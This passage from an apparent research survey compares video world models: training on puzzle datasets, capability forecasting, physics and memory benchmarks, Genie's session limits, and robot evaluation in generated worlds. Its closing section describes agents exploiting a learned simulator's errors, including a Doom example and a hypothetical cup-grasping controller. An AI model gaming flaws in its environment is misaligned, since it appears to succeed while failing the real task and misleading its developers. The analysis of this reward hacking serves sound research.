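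The scoring might hide some jumps. An average over 50 tasks can rise smoothly even if each task improves suddenly, as long as the jumps happen at different times. Partial marks smooth the curve further, since a dot that fetches the key and then gets lost still earns most of the credit.

The plateau is also weaker evidence of a limit than it might seem. The paper attributes it to the design of current video models, but the researchers adjusted Wan 2.2 with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. A fully retrained or larger model might have kept improving. The experiment does show that more examples of the same puzzles stopped helping this model while it still performed far worse than people.

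In August, an overlapping group tried adding more kinds of puzzle. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VBVR-Pro*, describe a set of 300 tasks, half of them revised from VBVR and half new. They trained on 250 and held back 50. Because they used the same version of Wan 2.2, it is possible to compare the effects of the two datasets:

| Test | Before training | Trained on VBVR | Trained on VBVR-Pro |
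|---|---|---|---|
| VBVR-Pro, 50 in-domain tasks | 0.157 | 0.548 | 0.808 |
| VBVR-Pro, 50 out-of-domain tasks | 0.207 | 0.486 | 0.532 |
| V-ReasonBench | 10.2 | 18.1 | 38.2 |
| *Thinking with Video* benchmark, visual part | 25.7 | 30.7 | 52.9 |
| RISE-Video | 62.8 | 65.9 | 66.2 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that covering more kinds of reasoning matters more for transfer than adding examples of the same kinds. The plateau in the first study supports this conclusion by making it unlikely that the extra clips alone produced the gains. But the new tasks were also harder and more visually varied. By the group's count, 47% of them require several steps of reasoning, compared with 7% of the revised ones. A cleaner experiment would draw the same number of clips from 50, 100 and 250 tasks of similar difficulty.

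The gain on the held-back tasks was a modest 0.046. This figure may understate the value of variety, because some of those tasks could be revised versions of puzzles that the VBVR model had practised. Gains on the outside tests ranged from very large to almost zero.

Scores on some individual puzzles jump in ways that the averages don't reflect. In the *Thinking with Video* benchmark, the model solved no square or hexagonal mazes before training or after training on VBVR. After training on VBVR-Pro, it solved 76% of the square mazes and all of the hexagonal ones, but still no circular ones. On V-ReasonBench, its success rate at Sudoku was 2% before training, 0% after VBVR and 76% after VBVR-Pro. VBVR-Pro includes both mazes and Sudoku, so the model had probably practised similar puzzles. Its failure on every circular maze also suggests that it hasn't learned a general ability to solve mazes.

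Changing the reward also helped. Xu and colleagues took a smaller Wan model already trained on VBVR-Pro and compared further ordinary training with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several attempts and learns from their scores. Both methods used the same 50,000 puzzles. Ordinary training raised the overall score from 0.470 to 0.503, while reinforcement learning raised it to 0.548 with rule-based scores but only to 0.508 with a language model as the judge. As in the cube experiment, the gain came from specifying more precisely what counts as right, which is easy in a simulator and difficult in real-world footage.

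### Predicting a jump before it happens

Researchers have proposed several ways to predict the abilities of larger language models. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues fine-tune small models, training them further on the task of interest, which makes the ability appear in smaller models than it otherwise would. By varying the amount of fine-tuning data, they estimate how large a model would need to be to show the ability without fine-tuning. In some cases, they could predict whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have it. That range is useful to a developer planning the next model, but too short for a forecast several generations ahead.

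In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Yangjun Ruan and colleagues use the published scores of many existing models, instead of training new ones, to estimate a few underlying abilities. They then relate these abilities to each model family's training compute. Performance on harder skills tends to follow an S-shaped curve as the abilities grow. A forecaster can fit the early part of the curve to weaker models and predict how well stronger ones will perform.

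*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie et al., 2025) re-examined existing results and found that scores on downstream tasks, which test something useful rather than measuring the loss, followed a simple trend in only a minority of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend. The three shapes of cube model illustrate this problem in video, since a forecaster using the narrow one would have been much more pessimistic than a forecaster using the wide one.

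No published work appears to apply either forecasting method to generative world models, or to video models more generally. The cube extrapolations come closest to a forecast of ability in video, but they differ by a factor of about 18,000 for frame accuracy alone.

Some results suggest that fine-tuning could help with forecasting. Before training on VBVR-Pro, a Wan model with 5 billion parameters scored 0.094 on the benchmark and one with 14 billion scored 0.100. After training, they scored 0.470 and 0.562. Fine-tuning brought out a difference that was barely visible in the original scores, which is the effect that Snell and colleagues exploit. But the two models belong to different versions of Wan, and a forecast would need a series of models that differed only in scale.

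The observational method would be harder to transfer. It needs many models with known training compute and scores on the same tests. Xu and colleagues scored more than 30 models, but companies such as Google don't disclose the compute used to train theirs. None of the models in that comparison is a live world model. To forecast a jump in one, a developer would have to train several sizes with the same data and method, then test how often each correctly keeps track of a hidden object after one action, two actions and so on. The error per action might then give early warning of a jump, which a score for the whole session would not.

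## Benchmarks for physics, memory and control

Early warning of a jump in capability would require counting errors action by action, which few benchmarks do. Most give one score per clip or session, and the meaning of that score depends heavily on whether software measured the video or an AI model rated it.

### Colliding balls and filmed experiments

In 2024, Bingyi Kang and colleagues tested video models on simple physics. A simulator drew flat shapes that slid in a straight line, fell in an arc or bounced off one another, so the group knew exactly how every clip should continue. Diffusion models trained on these clips predicted the motion almost perfectly for speeds and sizes within the training range. Outside that range, their errors were roughly ten times as large, and neither more data nor a larger model fixed them. The models seemed to copy the nearest training example. If all the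 squares in training were blue and all the balls red, a blue ball could turn into a square partway through a clip.

Those models were small and trained only on moving shapes, so the experiment doesn't show how Genie would do. It would also be hard to repeat on a commercial model, because only the developer knows which cases are out-of-domain. The VBVR researchers could make the comparison because they chose the extra training videos themselves.

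In January 2025, Saman Motamed and colleagues introduced Physics-IQ, which tests video models against real footage. They filmed each of 66 small experiments, such as a row of toppling dominoes, twice from three angles. A model receives the opening of a video and generates the next five seconds. A program then compares where, when and how much things move in the generated and real videos. Two takes of the same experiment never match exactly, so the group set 100% at the similarity between them. The best of eight models scored 29.5%. OpenAI's first Sora scored 10%, though its videos were the hardest for an AI judge to tell from real ones.

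The best scores on Physics-IQ roughly doubled within the year. Magi-1, an open video model from the Chinese company Sand AI, scored about 56% when it continued a video clip, but only about 30% when it started from a single image. The winner of a Physics-IQ contest in October 2025 scored 62.6% by using a JEPA to search among candidate videos, a method that a live world model can't use.

Sora's result makes sense because a video's appearance and its physics depend on different things. If a ball bounces off a wall at the wrong angle, every frame can still be sharp and correctly lit. The mistake shows only in how the ball's position changes between frames, so a viewer focused on the lighting may miss it. Kang's flat shapes show the reverse, since they looked nothing like the real world but moved correctly within the training range.

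Two other benchmarks from 2025 rely on human or AI judges. For VideoPhy-2, Hritik Bansal and colleagues wrote prompts for 200 actions and had people rate the resulting clips. On the hard subset, only 22% of the best model's clips both followed the prompt and obeyed everyday physics. WorldModelBench, by Dacheng Li and colleagues, uses an AI judge trained on human labels to check for specific violations, such as objects that pass through each other or liquid that vanishes. Both benchmarks assess whether a clip is believable, but neither tests a model while a player is controlling it.

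### A thousand walks through generated worlds

Xu, Sui and colleagues (2026) point out in *WorldRoamBench* that VBench and similar tests involve no live control. This is also true of the VBench 2 physics scores that Odyssey publishes. *WorldRoamBench*, which comes from a different group than VBVR-Pro, tests interactive models on 1,006 cases: 648 for action, 211 for memory and 147 for physics. Each case consists of a starting image and a list of key presses lasting 10 to 60 seconds. Four keys move the player and four turn the view.

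The group ran twelve models in first-person view, where the player looks through the character's eyes. The overall score, out of 100, is the plain average of the other four scores.

| Model | Developer | Overall | Action | Vision | Physics | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 3 | Google DeepMind | 70.3 | 76.3 | 66.2 | 66.7 | 72.1 |
| Lyra 2.0 | Nvidia | 69.6 | 90.8 | 69.6 | 51.5 | 66.5 |
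| Happy Oyster | Alibaba | 68.5 | 88.2 | 66.5 | 61.4 | 58.0 |
| HY-World 1.5 | Tencent | 64.0 | 87.4 | 66.1 | 40.4 | 62.0 |
| LingBot-World 2.0 | Ant Group | 63.9 | 90.7 | 68.6 | 43.5 | 52.8 |
| Matrix-Game 3.0 | Skywork | 60.3 | 91.3 | 68.7 | 25.6 | 55.8 |
| SANA-WM-AR | Nvidia | 59.4 | 75.7 | 74.4 | 22.9 | 64.5 |
| LingBot-World | Ant Group | 58.8 | 90.8 | 69.3 | 31.1 | 43.9 |
| SANA-WM | Nvidia | 54.6 | 70.4 | 71.4 | 17.4 | 59.2 |
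| Matrix-Game 2.0 | Skywork | 51.9 | 89.7 | 60.8 | 12.2 | 45.0 |
| Yume 1.5 | Shanghai AI Lab | 47.1 | 71.8 | 69.1 | 14.3 | 33.1 |
| minWM | ShengShu | 41.9 | 60.8 | 58.2 | 7.1 | 41.4 |

Genie 3 ranks first overall but eighth on action and ninth on vision. It leads because of physics and memory, the two areas where most other models are weak.

To score action, software reconstructs the camera's path from the finished video and infers which keys would have produced each group of four frames. Strict accuracy requires these to match the player's keys exactly. Partial accuracy gives credit for a shared component, for example when the player presses forward and the view moves forward but also swings right. A third measure compares the shape of the whole path with the ideal path. Genie 3 scored 62 for strict accuracy, 78 for partial accuracy and 89 for the path. It therefore went roughly the right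 way over several seconds, but often responded late to individual key presses or added a turn the player hadn't requested.

This comparison probably favors some of Genie 3's rivals. Genie 3 takes key presses directly, but Lyra 2.0 and both LingBot models can't, so the group converted the keys into a camera path for them. Lyra 2.0 also generates video in five-second batches of 80 frames. In live play, a key pressed just after a batch had started would have no effect for several seconds, but the action score doesn't count that delay. None of the ten open models generated video in real time on the single chip used for timing. The fastest, Yume 1.5, generated about 6.5 frames a second and needed 16.

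The vision score is about appearance. One network predicts how attractive people would find each frame, and another rates sharpness and noise. The group also measures drift as the relative fall from the best three seconds of a video to the worst:

D = (best − worst) / best

This definition detects a video that goes wrong in the middle and recovers, as Happy Oyster's and SANA-WM's tended to do after about five seconds, but it can't detect one that looks equally good throughout while the street changes into a different one.

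### Walking into walls

The physics score averages scores for mechanics, optics and 3D consistency. Mechanics covers collisions, passing through solid objects, deformation and gravity, and optics covers reflections and shadows. The 3D consistency score compares generated frames with reference views from the 3D software that produced the scene.

Mechanics separated the models most. First-person cases are judged by the reconstructed camera path, so a model fails if the player glides through a wall that should stop them. Genie 3 passed 61.5% of cases and Happy Oyster 45.5%, while no open model passed more than 7.4%. Google DeepMind and Alibaba don't disclose the sizes of their models, so it is unclear whether this gap reflects a jump with scale. Among the open models, size made no visible difference. Lyra 2.0, with 14 billion parameters, passed 4.8%, and the 2.6-billion-parameter version of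 SANA-WM that generates video in sequence passed 6.4%. Pass-or-fail marking may also hide progress, because a model in which the player slows down at the wall before going through it scores the same as one in which the player doesn't slow down at all.

Xu and colleagues found that Genie 3 was less likely to let the player pass through walls when the view included a held object, such as a weapon or a cup, than when the same scene showed no sign of a body. Describing the player as human in the text prompt didn't fully remove the difference. They suspect that the model partly relies on associations in its training data, where footage with a visible hand tends to come from a person or a game character who can't walk through walls. This resembles Kang's finding that video models copy the nearest example, though Genie 3 is far more capable than the models Kang studied.

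The open models scored much higher in third-person view. HY-World 1.5 passed none of the mechanics cases in first-person view but 41% in third-person view. A visible body may have helped, as the held objects did. But the group also used an AI judge instead of the camera path to score the third-person cases, and excluded runs in which the character vanished or jumped about. The published scores aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

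### Returning to the same place

Memory is the hardest of the four to measure, because a model that fails to return to the starting point may seem to have forgotten it. Earlier tests compared pairs of frames from the way out and the way back, which cannot separate steering errors from memory errors. Xu and colleagues instead split each video at the point where the player turns back and reconstruct a 3D point cloud from each half.

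Let δ be the average distance from a point in the outward cloud to the nearest point in the return cloud. Even two perfect reconstructions would not coincide point for point, so the group estimates the unavoidable distance, σ, by comparing two random halves of the same cloud. Then

retention = min(1, σ / δ)

If σ is 2 centimetres and δ is 5, retention is 0.4. The same calculation in the other direction penalises structures that were not there before. The memory score is the harmonic mean of the two results, which is low if either one is low, so a model can't do well by keeping the old buildings and adding new ones in front of them.

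The method misses changes in appearance because the point clouds record only where surfaces are. If a red door reappeared blue, the model could still get a perfect score. The results also don't include a score for real footage, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap between Genie 3's 72 and a perfect 100 comes from forgetting and how much from the reconstruction. A score of 100 is at least attainable, since about a fifth of the first-person cases reached it.

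Longer sessions affected memory much more than control:

| First-person score | Up to 15 seconds | 15 to 30 seconds | 30 to 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action, average of twelve models | 82.6 | 83.8 | 79.6 |
| Vision, average of twelve models | 71.9 | 68.1 | 62.2 |
| Memory, average of twelve models | 65.4 | 54.5 | 41.3 |
| Memory, Genie 3 | 80.1 | 72.2 | 61.8 |
| Memory, Matrix-Game 3.0 | 73.0 | 59.8 | 29.9 |
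| Memory, SANA-WM | 70.8 | 46.5 | 61.0 |

In the longest sessions, Matrix-Game 3.0 still scored 90 for action, so the controls worked well even though the world kept changing out of the player's view. A short test would not have revealed this memory problem, because the model's memory score for sessions of up to 15 seconds was the fourth best of the twelve. Across the whole group, memory scores in short sessions barely predicted how well memory lasted.

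SANA-WM's score falls by 24 points and then rises by 15, although a model's memory of a place is unlikely to improve with a longer absence. The three columns use different cases, and each has only about 35 of the 103 first-person memory cases. Differences of a few points between models, or between one year's model and the next, are therefore weak evidence.

### How secure the ranking is

Genie 3 leads Lyra 2.0 by 0.7 points overall. No more than 56 of the first-person cases test mechanics, so Lyra 2.0 would have ranked first if five verdicts on Genie 3 had been different. Even with all 56 cases, a pass rate of 61.5% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 13 points. Genie 3 is therefore well ahead of every open model on mechanics but not clearly ahead of Happy Oyster.

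The ranking also depends on the equal weights. Without the physics score, Lyra 2.0 would lead by 75.6 to 71.5. A filmmaker who wants a controllable camera should weight the scores differently from someone who wants an environment for training robots.

In the third-person view, which tested only five models, Happy Oyster ranks first with 70.7 and Genie 3 second with 61.9. The lead authors work at Alibaba, which makes Happy Oyster, and the benchmark's AI judge, Qwen3-VL-PLUS, is also an Alibaba model. The ranking depends on the group's decision to multiply each model's average by the share of cases in which the character stayed continuously trackable, which was 96% for Happy Oyster and 84% for Genie 3. Without that step, Genie 3 would lead by 73.8 to 73.3.

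The decision is sensible because the physics and memory scores leave out the cases in which a model lost its character. LingBot-World 2.0 would otherwise have scored 71.2 despite losing its character almost half the time. The judge also shows no obvious favouritism, as it passed Genie 3 on 71% of the third-person mechanics cases and Happy Oyster on 52%. An outside group should still repeat the test before anyone relies on such a small lead.

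### A second benchmark

*WBENCH* (Ying, Hu and colleagues, 2026), published a month earlier, tested 20 models on 289 cases with 1,058 turns, each a single instruction. Some instructions move the player around, while others make a character jump, bring in a helicopter, or switch to the view from its cockpit. Only models that accept text could take these other instructions, and they did worst at switching the view, averaging 31 out of 100. All 20 models could attempt the 158 navigation cases.

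Seven models appear in both benchmarks. The closest match for memory in WBench is a test in which the view turns away and back, and a network scores how similar the frame after the return is to the first. A stricter version lowers the score if the picture hardly changed in between.

| Model | Physics, WorldRoamBench | Physics, WBench | Memory, WorldRoamBench | Return test, WBench | Stricter return test, WBench |
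|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 3 | 66.7 | 65.7 | 72.1 | 79.9 | 78.4 |
| Happy Oyster | 61.4 | 63.5 | 58.0 | 77.7 | 75.8 |
| HY-World 1.5 | 40.4 | 66.3 | 62.0 | 90.6 | 84.9 |
| LingBot-World | 31.1 | 71.2 | 43.9 | 92.7 | 67.1 |
| Matrix-Game 3.0 | 25.6 | 59.4 | 55.8 | 81.0 | 80.4 |
| Yume 1.5 | 14.3 | 65.2 | 33.1 | 71.5 | 71.4 |
| Matrix-Game 2.0 | 12.2 | 57.1 | 45.0 | 64.5 | 64.5 |

A view that barely moves is easy to restore, which is why LingBot-World scores highest of the seven models on the ordinary return test but 26 points lower on the stricter one. Agreement with WorldRoamBench on memory also rises from 0.21 on the ordinary test to 0.68 on the stricter one, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order of models. Seven models are too few for a precise figure, but any memory test clearly needs to check that the view has moved.

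Genie 3 ranks sixth of the seven models on control in both benchmarks, ahead of only Yume 1.5, so its low action score in WorldRoamBench is less likely to be an artifact of that benchmark's method.

The benchmarks' results differ most on physics. LingBot-World has the second-highest physics score of the 20 models in WBench, just behind the clip model Wan 2.7, but it passed only 3.8% of the first-person mechanics cases in WorldRoamBench. Many of WorldRoamBench's tests send the player straight at an obstacle. A model that renders convincing water and cloth can do well in WBench without being tested on whether the player stops at a wall.

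### What the AI judges reward

Across the 20 models in WBench, physics scores have a correlation of 0.84 with video quality and −0.15 with navigation. Ying and colleagues conclude that models get plausible physics from broad training on video and not from training in control. The correlation with video quality could also arise because the judges give higher physics scores to cleaner-looking video. Both parts of the physics score come from AI models that watch the video, one a general model and the other trained on experts' ratings of visible faults.

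Across WorldRoamBench's twelve first-person models, the correlation between vision and physics scores is only about 0.18, which shows that the strong link between visual quality and physics scores in WBench does not hold for world models in general. The comparison is rough because the two benchmarks define video quality differently and include different models, and much of WorldRoamBench's physics score comes from camera paths and reference views. It therefore doesn't prove that WBench's judges confuse visual quality with physics.

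| Benchmark | What the model generates | Cases | Who or what judges the physics | What full marks mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-IQ | The next five seconds of a filmed experiment | 66 experiments, three angles each | A program that compares movement | As close to reality as a second take |
| VideoPhy-2 | A clip of a described action | 200 actions | People, or an AI judge trained on their ratings | The raters see the right action and no broken rule |
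| WorldModelBench | A clip from a prompt | 350 | An AI judge trained on human labels | The judge finds no violation |
| WBench | Two to nine turns of instructions | 289 | Two AI judges | Top marks from both judges |
| WorldRoamBench | 10 to 60 seconds of keyboard play | 1,006, of which 147 test physics | Camera paths, reference views and an AI judge | Every check passed |

Ying and colleagues checked their scores against human judgment. They had 400 crowdworkers compare pairs of videos without knowing which models had made them, then compared the resulting ranking of models with the automatic one. The rank correlation was at least 0.94 on all ten aspects, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because each comparison included only four to six models. With six models, two rankings that differ only in the order of one neighbouring pair have a correlation of 0.94. The check shows that the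 scores can be used to distinguish good models from bad ones, but not that a three-point rise from one year to the next is real. The crowdworkers may also have been as easily swayed by a video's visual appeal as an AI judge.

AI judges pose another problem for forecasters because companies update or withdraw them. Scores from 2026 and 2027 are comparable only if the same version of the judge produced both. Ying and colleagues recorded the exact version of their general judge, so a later group could at least try to reuse it, or rescore the old videos with a new one.

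### Genie 2, Genie 3 and Genie 4

Reports differ on how long Genie 2 can keep a world consistent, which complicates using Google DeepMind's successive models to measure progress. In its December announcement, Google DeepMind (2024) claimed consistent worlds for up to a minute but added that most of its examples lasted 10 to 20 seconds. Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state of its simulated worlds* later described the minute as a theoretical limit, since the model often began to invent things much earlier. BGR's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 3, Claims It Can Create Video Game Worlds In Real-Time* put the figure at less than 20 seconds.

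In August 2025, Parker-Holder and Fruchter claimed that Genie 3's worlds stayed largely consistent for several minutes and that its memory of what a place looked like lasted up to one minute. Subscribers who got access in January 2026 could play for only 60 seconds at a time, mainly because each session tied up expensive chips.

Genie 4 followed in October 2026. According to The Indian Express, it keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, "double its predecessor's limit". Two minutes is double Genie 3's memory or session limit, but less than the several minutes of consistency claimed for Genie 3. Google DeepMind still puts continuous play at a few minutes.

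Depending on which figures a forecaster puts in a row, progress is reversing, slowing down, speeding up or absent:

| Series | Genie 2, December 2024 | Genie 3, August 2025 | Genie 4, October 2026 | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest consistent session claimed | 1 minute | Several minutes | 2 minutes | A rise, then a fall |
| Typical example, then memory, then consistency | 15 seconds | 1 minute | 2 minutes | Fast growth, then slower |
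| Limit quoted in the press | 1 minute | 1 minute | 2 minutes | No growth, then a doubling |
| Session open to subscribers | None | 1 minute | About 1 minute | No growth |

The second series mixes three different quantities, but it is the one that a reader of headlines would most naturally compile. It doubles every four months from Genie 2 to Genie 3, then takes almost 15 months to double once from Genie 3 to Genie 4. By the end of 2027, the faster rate would give sessions of about 23 minutes and the slower rate about four minutes. The figure for subscribers would still be one minute, which reflects the price of chips more than the model.

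A fixed test would be far better than any of these. Genie 3's memory score in WorldRoamBench falls from 80 in the shortest sessions to 62 in the longest, which suggests that the model's memory of a place fades gradually over the first minute rather than disappearing all at once when the minute is up. Both benchmarks came out before Genie 4. Running the same cases on Genie 4 would give the first independent measurement of Google DeepMind's progress over a year.

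### Running for hours

Duration alone is an even weaker sign of progress. ABot-World-0, released in July 2026, runs for hours. That is more than a hundred times longer than a two-minute limit, but the two figures measure different things. A model that uses only a sliding window of recent frames, like Runway's, can generate a street for hours and still be unable to return to the corner where the walk began.

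Total running time reflects a world model's stability and hardware, not its memory. A comparison of ABot-World-0 and Genie 4 should therefore test what is in a room when the user returns after one, five and thirty minutes away.

### Scores worth following

Among the existing measures, memory in sessions of 30 to 60 seconds looks like the most useful early indicator. Software computes it from geometry, current models are far from the maximum, and a good result would matter to both players and robot developers. Genie 3's score of 62 is the baseline. A later model that scored 80 would have about the same memory in these sessions as Genie 3 has in sessions of up to 15 seconds, and the 18-point gain would be a little larger than the unexplained swing in SANA-WM's score. With more test cases, a smaller gain would be meaningful.

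First-person mechanics is promising for a different reason. Open models score close to zero on it, so if one reached Genie 3's level and its developer published results for several model sizes, outsiders could see whether the ability had arrived suddenly or gradually. The published results would have to include how far the camera went into the wall as well as whether it got through.

WBench comes closest to counting errors per action. It reports that navigation scores fall by 33 points between the first turn and the fourth and later turns, compared with 13 points for changes to the scene and 9 for a character's actions. It scores navigation from camera paths, without an AI judge. If a model were nearly as accurate on its fourth turn as on its first, much of the problem of accumulating errors would be solved, and a forecaster could see the drop in scores shrink before whole sessions became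 reliable.

Physics-IQ remains the best test of physics in finished clips because it compares them with real footage, provided that forecasters compare only scores from the same kind of input. The vision scores are useful for choosing a model that makes attractive pictures. WBench's physics score and WorldRoamBench's third-person scores deserve less weight in a forecast until someone has tested their judges on pairs of videos that look equally good but differ in physical accuracy.

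## Whether the simulations are good enough to use

A robot maker needs to know whether a robot that does well in the simulation will also do well outside it, and most benchmarks don't measure this. Researchers investigate it with closed-loop tests, in which an agent acts inside the model's output and each action affects what comes next.

### Why appearance is a poor guide

*WorldArena* (Shang, Li et al., 2026) compared 14 models on scenes of a two-armed robot handling objects. Google's Veo 3.1 scored 0.66 for image quality, while Ctrl-World, a model built for robots, scored 0.35. But for how closely the generated arm followed the correct path, Ctrl-World scored 0.48 and Veo 3.1 scored 0.12. The comparison is a little unfair to Veo, because the researchers could train Ctrl-World further on videos of this robot but didn't have the access to do the same with Veo.

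The group also combined 16 measures of video quality into one score. The score's correlation was 0.83 with people's ratings of the videos, 0.60 with how useful the videos were for training robots, and 0.36 with success at planning a robot's actions. The last two figures come from only six models, so neither is reliably different from zero.

A robot can fail because of a detail that hardly changes the picture, such as a gripper closing a centimetre to the left of a bottle. The model also has to predict what happens when an agent tries actions that nobody recorded. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) therefore treats the purpose of a world model as simulating possibilities that an agent can act on, not just plausible-looking futures.

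An agent's success is still an imperfect measure of its world model. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) points out that an agent can fail because of poor exploration, badly chosen rewards or weak search, even if the model's predictions are right. A good test therefore changes only the world model.

### Ranking robot controllers

A robot company may train many versions of a controller, the program that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Testing them all on real robots is slow, so the company would like to pick out the best one in simulation.

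To check whether a simulation can do this, a tester gives a controller an instruction and a picture of a real starting scene. The controller chooses a short series of movements, and the world model generates the images that would follow, which the controller uses to choose its next movements. A person or an AI judge then decides whether the robot completed the task. The tester repeats this with many scenes and several controllers, runs the same controllers on a real robot, and compares how they rank in the simulation and on the robot.

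Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) ran this test at Google DeepMind and reported it in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*. They trained Veo 2 further on robot recordings until it could generate views from four cameras to match a sequence of planned arm positions. They then tested eight versions of a Gemini Robotics controller on five tasks, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Each rollout lasted eight seconds, and people judged the results. The whole study included more than 1,600 trials on real robots.

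The simulator ranked the controllers accurately but underestimated how often they succeeded. The group measured errors in the ranking with the mean maximum rank violation:

MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| vᵢⱼ

Here n is the number of controllers, Rᵢ is the real success rate of controller i, and vᵢⱼ is 1 if the simulation puts controllers i and j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Suppose three controllers succeed 70%, 60% and 30% of the time in reality, but 40%, 45% and 10% of the time in simulation. The simulation has swapped the top two, so each has a violation of 0.10, the third has none, and the average is about 0.07. The measure ignores that all the simulated rates are far too low. It also treats a swap between two similar controllers as a minor error, which suits a company that would be happy with either.

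Choromanski and colleagues also tested unfamiliar conditions by using an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a small toy, a large toy or a new object for the robot to pick up, then building the same scenes in the laboratory. For the strongest controller, the simulator predicted which changes would do the most harm, with an MMRV of 0.06 and a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and real success rates. If that correlation covers only the four changes, unrelated random numbers would produce a correlation this high about 7% of the time, so the result is encouraging but not strong evidence. New objects were the hardest change, and all the controllers did badly with them, which made the controllers difficult to tell apart.

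Shang and colleagues ran a similar test with five controllers, but compared the world models with a hand-built simulator rather than a real robot. Ctrl-World's results correlated strongly with the simulator's, and those of Nvidia's Cosmos-Predict 2.5 correlated more weakly. Both models overestimated success, perhaps because they had learned too much from recordings of successful attempts. Veo underestimated it, so a success rate from a generated world needs to be checked against real trials before it is used as a forecast.

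Scardecchia and Yang, whose easier-to-predict latents also reduced training costs, made the most recent comparison with real robots. With a vision-language model as the judge, their changes to the encoder and decoder raised the correlation between simulated and real evaluations by up to 0.45. That is a big improvement, but it is the best case, and a rise from 0.1 to 0.55 would be much less useful than one from 0.5 to 0.95. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, supports using correlation as the measure because it considers consistent rankings and reliable decisions more informative than accurate pixels.

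### Planning before acting

A robot can also use a world model to plan while it works. *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests this by having an agent propose several plans and a world model generate a video of each plan's predicted outcome. The agent scores the videos, acts on the best plan, looks at the result and starts again. The agents worked in conventional simulators of homes and of a robot arm, so the study measures how useful world models are for planning, but not whether the results transfer to the real world.

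| Task | Without a world model | Best result with one, main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Identify a partly hidden object (551 episodes) | 50.3% | 64.8% |
| Find where a photograph was taken (144 episodes) | 35.4% | 46.5% |
| Answer questions about a home (184 questions) | Score of 45.7 | Score of 48.6 |
| Move objects with a robot arm (200 episodes) | 44.5% | 46.5% |

World models helped most when the agent had to imagine a view from somewhere else. With the stronger robot arm controller, the gain was only four episodes out of 200. The weaker controller improved from 24.0% to 44.7%, about what the stronger one achieved without a world model. A world model may therefore make up for a weak controller but add little to a strong one.

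Simulating more futures before each decision also helped. When one model went from an average of 3 simulations per episode to 11, its success at identifying hidden objects rose from 53.4% to 61.0%. A delivery robot that has to react within a second may not have time for the extra simulations.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that precise control matters more than visual quality, because agents tended to succeed more often with models that followed their actions more faithfully. But the best model at identifying hidden objects was Runway's Gen-4, a commercial video generator that took only text instructions and had no extra training for the task. Better general video models may be enough where planning mostly means imagining another view, even if they do little to help a robot grip objects.

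Shang and colleagues relied more on the world models, using them to generate videos of the task being done, which a second network converted into movements for the robot. The best success rates on two tasks were 20% and 35%, compared with 77% and 66% for an ordinary controller.

### Training inside a generated world

An agent can also practise in a generated world. The developer trains a world model on recordings, along with a reward model that recognises success. The agent acts in the world model's rollouts and learns from the predicted rewards. After training, the developer tests the agent in the original environment, ideally comparing it with a copy that had no such practice.

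*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, a Google DeepMind agent that learned to find diamonds in the game *Minecraft* by training inside a world model. Finding a diamond takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of recorded play and never played the game during training. An earlier Dreamer, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), also found diamonds, but only by playing the game itself for up to 100 million steps.

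Hafner and colleagues then ran Dreamer 4 in the real game for 1,000 one-hour episodes, each in a new world. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and it found a diamond in 0.7%, or about seven episodes. An agent built on Google's Gemma 3 model, which only imitated the recordings, made an iron pickaxe in 11%. The advantage of practising in the world model was larger for the harder items. The diamonds show that such training can work over a very long task, but a 0.7% success rate would be far too low for deploying a robot.

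A person tried 16 tasks inside Dreamer 4's world model of *Minecraft*, such as building a wall or riding a boat, and completed 14. In the best earlier *Minecraft* model, 5 of the tasks could be completed. But Dreamer 4's model has access to only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed.

The same study suggests a way around the shortage of video with recorded actions. When Hafner and colleagues supplied the actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, the model gained 85% of the benefit of having them all on one measure of prediction accuracy and 100% on another. It could also apply actions learned in the game's ordinary landscapes to two very different regions that it had seen only in video without recorded actions. It isn't clear that this would work across web video, where the people and machines on screen don't share one set of controls.

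Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WorldArena 2.0*, trained robot controllers inside seven world models, on two tasks and with three kinds of reward. They tested the controllers in a conventional simulator:

| Controller | Ringing a bell | Adjusting a bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 43.8% | 55.1% |
| After practice in the best world model | 75.0% | 70.7% |
| After practice in the conventional simulator itself | 87.3% | 78.9% |

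Practising in the best generated worlds produced about 72% and 66% of the improvement that came from practising in the test environment. All 42 combinations of model, task and reward brought some improvement, though the smallest was about one percentage point. These figures are somewhat inflated because the group ran each combination once and reported the best success rate reached during training.

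The evidence from a real robot is much more limited. In a multi-stage bottle-lifting task, controllers trained in the two best world models made 25% and 30% progress, compared with 10% for a controller without that training. Jin and colleagues ran only 10 to 20 physical trials per condition, and partial progress does not mean the robot lifted the bottle.

### Learning the simulator's mistakes

An agent trained in a generated world can learn to exploit the simulator's errors, as Ha and Schmidhuber's agent did in a learned simulation of Doom. Researchers call this model exploitation, and it is less of a danger when the simulator is used only for ranking.

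Training a controller in a world model makes the model's rare errors common. Suppose the model lets a robot arm pick up a cup without touching it, but only when the arm approaches from an unusual angle. A controller trained elsewhere may never use that angle, but one trained in the model is rewarded whenever it does, so it uses the angle more and more often. The resulting controller could be useless even if the model's average error on recorded video is tiny. A more accurate model has fewer such errors, but a more capable agent is better at finding those that remain.

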